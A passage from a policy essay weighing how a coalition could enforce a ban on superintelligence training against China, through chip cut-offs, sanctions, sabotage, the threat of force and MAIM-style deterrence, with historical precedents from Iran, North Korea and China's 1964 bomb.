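|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 million | 1.8 million | 66 years |
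| 9% | 1.9 million | 1.2 million | 36 years |
| 20% | 1.0 million | 320,000 | 15 years |
| 30% | 500,000 | 85,000 | 10 years |

The last column shows when China would no longer have enough chips to reach 10^27 FLOP within ten months. China could postpone that day by keeping some chips in storage and using broken servers for spare parts. Obsolescence would not help the coalition much, because old chips lose commercial value only when newer ones do the same work more cheaply. They still perform as many operations as before, and better training methods get more out of each operation.

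Stopping China's factories would matter more. If China lost 9% of its stock each year, it would need about 270,000 new H100-equivalents annually to replace what it lost. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make about 120,000 with Chinese memory in 2026, but just under a million in 2028. If the factories kept running, China's stock would soon start growing again even without imports.

Those factories depend on foreign machines that need regular servicing, above all SMIC's lithography machines from ASML. No published figure shows how long SMIC could keep them running without ASML's engineers and spare parts. The closest test came in October 2022, when American suppliers withdrew their staff from YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory. YMTC cut jobs and delayed its expansion, but it kept producing advanced memory and later grew again with more Chinese equipment.

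SMIC would probably suffer more than YMTC did, because YMTC's flash memory depends less on the finest lithography and YMTC kept some foreign suppliers after losing its American ones. A complete cut-off could plausibly reduce SMIC's advanced output within months, though stockpiled parts and Chinese engineers trained on the machines would lessen the effect. The cut-off would also need the Dutch government's consent, and ASML made about 36% of its sales in China in 2024.

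### How China could answer

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in products such as strong magnets and lasers. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and Ford had stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week. The two governments reached a deal in June, and in July Washington lifted restrictions it had imposed in May on chip-design software.

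In October 2025 China announced much broader rules, which would have covered foreign goods containing small amounts of its rare earths and required case-by-case review of uses in advanced chips. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

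China has put similar pressure on the Netherlands and Japan, American allies that make much of the equipment a coalition would want to withhold from China. That same month, China blocked exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Honda had to cut car production within weeks. In January 2026, during a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses.

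China's rare-earth controls stopped foreign factories within weeks, while cutting off China's chip supply would take years to shrink its stock. Other countries are building mines and magnet plants, which will weaken China's leverage over time. Governments that expected AI to cause human extinction would also accept car factory shutdowns to prevent it. But Washington has twice eased technology controls as part of a deal to restore rare-earth supplies, though it saw less at stake in those disputes.

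China could also respond by blockading Taiwan, which imports almost all its energy, and so stop most of the world's production of advanced chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would cut global output by about 5% in its first year and a war by about 10%. China would suffer more than the United States in either case. It could not count on capturing a working chip industry, because TSMC's machines need parts and engineers from abroad.

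### Seizure, sabotage and force

Host governments could cut Chinese customers off from rented chips within a day, and they could seize other chips on their way to China. Chips already in China are much harder to reach.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that China and the United States could agree in advance:

- switches inside declared clusters that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips;
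- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences;
- moving important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate them.

With these measures, governments could disable hardware without an invasion. But China would have to help install them while it was still cooperating, and they would not affect chips it had hidden. Each government would also gain the power to cripple the other's AI industry during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

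Cyberattacks could reach chips inside China but would probably damage only some of them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Refining MAIM* (2025). AI chips from different makers in separate data centres would be harder to destroy all at once. Operators who noticed an attack could switch off the power and restart training from the last saved version of the model.

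The earlier example of a project that needs 10^29 FLOP with present methods shows how much time such damage buys. The project's developers wait while their methods improve, then start the final run when further waiting would no longer save time. If someone divides their computing power by k, and methods improve by a factor of g each year, the finish moves back by

delay = ln(k) / ln(g) years

| Share of the project's chips lost | Delay if methods improve 3× a year | Delay if methods improve 6× a year |
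|---|---|---|
| 11% | 39 days | 24 days |
| 50% | 8 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

The calculation assumes that losing chips does not slow the improvement in methods. In practice it would, because developers need chips for experiments, so the delays could be longer. They would be shorter if the state replaced its chips. If methods improved 3× a year, saboteurs would have to destroy two-thirds of the remaining chips every year just to stop the finish from getting closer.

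The United States could use missiles to destroy a large, known site such as Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but it would be bombing the mainland of a country with more than 600 nuclear warheads. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and a single conventional strike might not change that. China could still respond with conventional missiles against American bases, or with cyberattacks. US agencies warned in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had already broken into American power, water and transport networks.

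Nor could an attacker safely disarm China first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory would have to be to justify a nuclear first strike:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the harm from a nuclear war, and I is the fixed loss from acting. If π is 10%, a strike is worthwhile only if the benefit of victory is at least nine times the harm from a nuclear war.

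The paper contrasts this with a race to build AI that matches or exceeds humans. The loser of that race would have no second strike, because the winner would dominate it in every field, so waiting would no longer be safe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly warns that rivals might risk nuclear escalation to stop the United States from gaining such power. American leaders could reason the same way about China, and might tolerate a training run slightly above the treaty's ceiling but still attack if they thought China was about to build such AI.

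### Iran, North Korea and China's own bomb

Defenders of a ban often point to Iran. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for limited force against a state pursuing a forbidden technology. Scher and colleagues add the UN sanctions on Iran, the 2015 nuclear agreement and Stuxnet.

Iran's lack of nuclear weapons is only weak evidence that the strikes on its nuclear sites worked. Before the strikes, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, inspectors could no longer confirm where it was. AI chips are also portable, so an attack on one data centre could leave the coalition knowing less about where China's other chips are.

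North Korea is a worse precedent. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its nuclear programme despite severe sanctions. MIRI presents the sanctions as a model for dealing with states that defy international norms, but Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop the programme. The sanctions were strongest when China enforced them, because China accounts for over 90% of North Korea's trade, and no country has similar power over China.

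Other states could use some of the methods they used against Iran's nuclear programme. They could slow China's AI development by withholding parts and sabotaging equipment, and they could offer to lift sanctions in exchange for inspections, as they did with Iran in 2015. But China would be harder to pressure than Iran was, because it already has nuclear weapons and could force American factories to close by withholding exports.

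China's own bomb is a closer precedent. China refused to join the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. That year President Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb that October. When the two presidents were considering action, China had a small economy and no nuclear weapons. An attack today would be far more dangerous, although American leaders might also see a greater threat.

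### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states might restrain each other without a ban. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying.

Under the proposal, rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. It also recommends inspections, talks about where the limits lie, and building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says something like this may develop by default. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

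The limits that would trigger sabotage are hard to define. Hendrycks has suggested setting one at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that this is dangerously late, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. The team also considers the case for inspections circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspectors, but a state may need inspectors to know when to carry out the threat.

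AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains how poor visibility could lead to war. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might watch the chips and miss a better training method, as when DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. If each side knows that the other may attack on a mistaken suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

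The threat of sabotage may also be too weak. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a victim may not know who attacked it and that attackers can't be sure sabotage will work.

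In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states will spy on and sabotage a threatening project with or without agreed rules, so agreed rules are better than none. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think that limits can work without being exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested the limit by taking down its power grid.

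They reply to Rehman and colleagues that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that this would be very unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends almost the opposite, which is to make the AI industry more resilient so that an attack on it would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, over threats of preventive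 war. Resilience makes sense for a country that fears an attack on its economy, but it would also protect a forbidden project from a coalition trying to enforce a ban.

The reply that sabotage will happen anyway is convincing, but it does not show that sabotage would delay China for long. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves present MAIM as a way to gain some years while states build something more stable. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests setting the limits earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. These are much easier to detect than automated research, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would still be too low to monitor from outside.

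### Three cases

China could be inside the agreement and honest, inside and cheating, or outside. The table compares what each tool could achieve.

| Tool | Inside and honest | Inside and cheating | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and inspections | Reassure other members | Help to find large sites, may miss small ones | Unavailable |
| Cutting off chips and servicing | China helps to impose it on others | Starts only after discovery | Slows growth, leaves the existing stock |
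| Sanctions | Strong against smaller states | China can block a joint decision | Costly to both sides |
| Sabotage | Unnecessary against China | Could delay a known project | Could delay projects, invites the same in return |
| Force | Credible against weaker states | Risks nuclear war | Risks nuclear war |

If China complies with the ban, enforcement against it consists mainly of proving its compliance to the US government. The coalition would then need its harsher tools only for other states, and China's help would make those tools much stronger. China can stop Huawei from selling chips to a state outside the agreement, refuse to help that state withstand sanctions, and let a Security Council resolution pass.

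If China joins and then cheats, the other members will still have a register of declared chips and inspectors who know the main sites, so they can judge what is missing better than if it had never joined. Their best first move might be to let China return to compliance by giving up the hidden chips and accepting more inspections. China's leaders would have good reason to accept if their own officials had deceived them. If they had ordered the project themselves, the offer would test whether they were willing to end it.

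The United States could also threaten to resume its own AI development. This would not require military strikes or help from allies, and China might fear it more than sanctions. But the threat is hard to believe from a government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, including Americans. A government that considers the danger small could make the threat more credibly, though it would also be more likely to leave the agreement over a false alarm.

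If China stays outside the ban, the coalition has no inspectors in Chinese factories, and China has no need to hide its project. It could openly use a million H100-equivalents, a third of its stock, if its engineers could make them work together. The example project, which would need 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, would then take just under three years instead of about five with 100,000 chips, assuming methods improve 3× a year. The coalition could keep the project from growing much larger by cutting off chips and servicing, but this would do little to extend those three years.

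In reply to critics, MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed without every country. The coalition would deny chips to states outside it, monitor them, and offer access to its computing clusters as an incentive to join. It could also discourage researchers from moving to those states, and arrest people who carried out forbidden research there.

This is persuasive for a country with few chips and no chip industry. China has millions of chips, makes its own and trains its own researchers, so it has much less need for anything the coalition could offer or withhold. MIRI calls it "vital" that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and counts China among the key members. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* describes a hypothetical alliance of six countries, including China, that no sceptical leader would dare to defy. The reply therefore does not cover a ban that China refuses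 to join.

The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere survived without China, which had carried out more than 20 such tests by 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to it because China's tests did not threaten their existence. But an AI ban aims to prevent something that its supporters think could kill everyone the first time it happens. Without China, a coalition might still gain several years by holding back its own companies and slowing Chinese ones, but only if its members agreed to stop while China continued.
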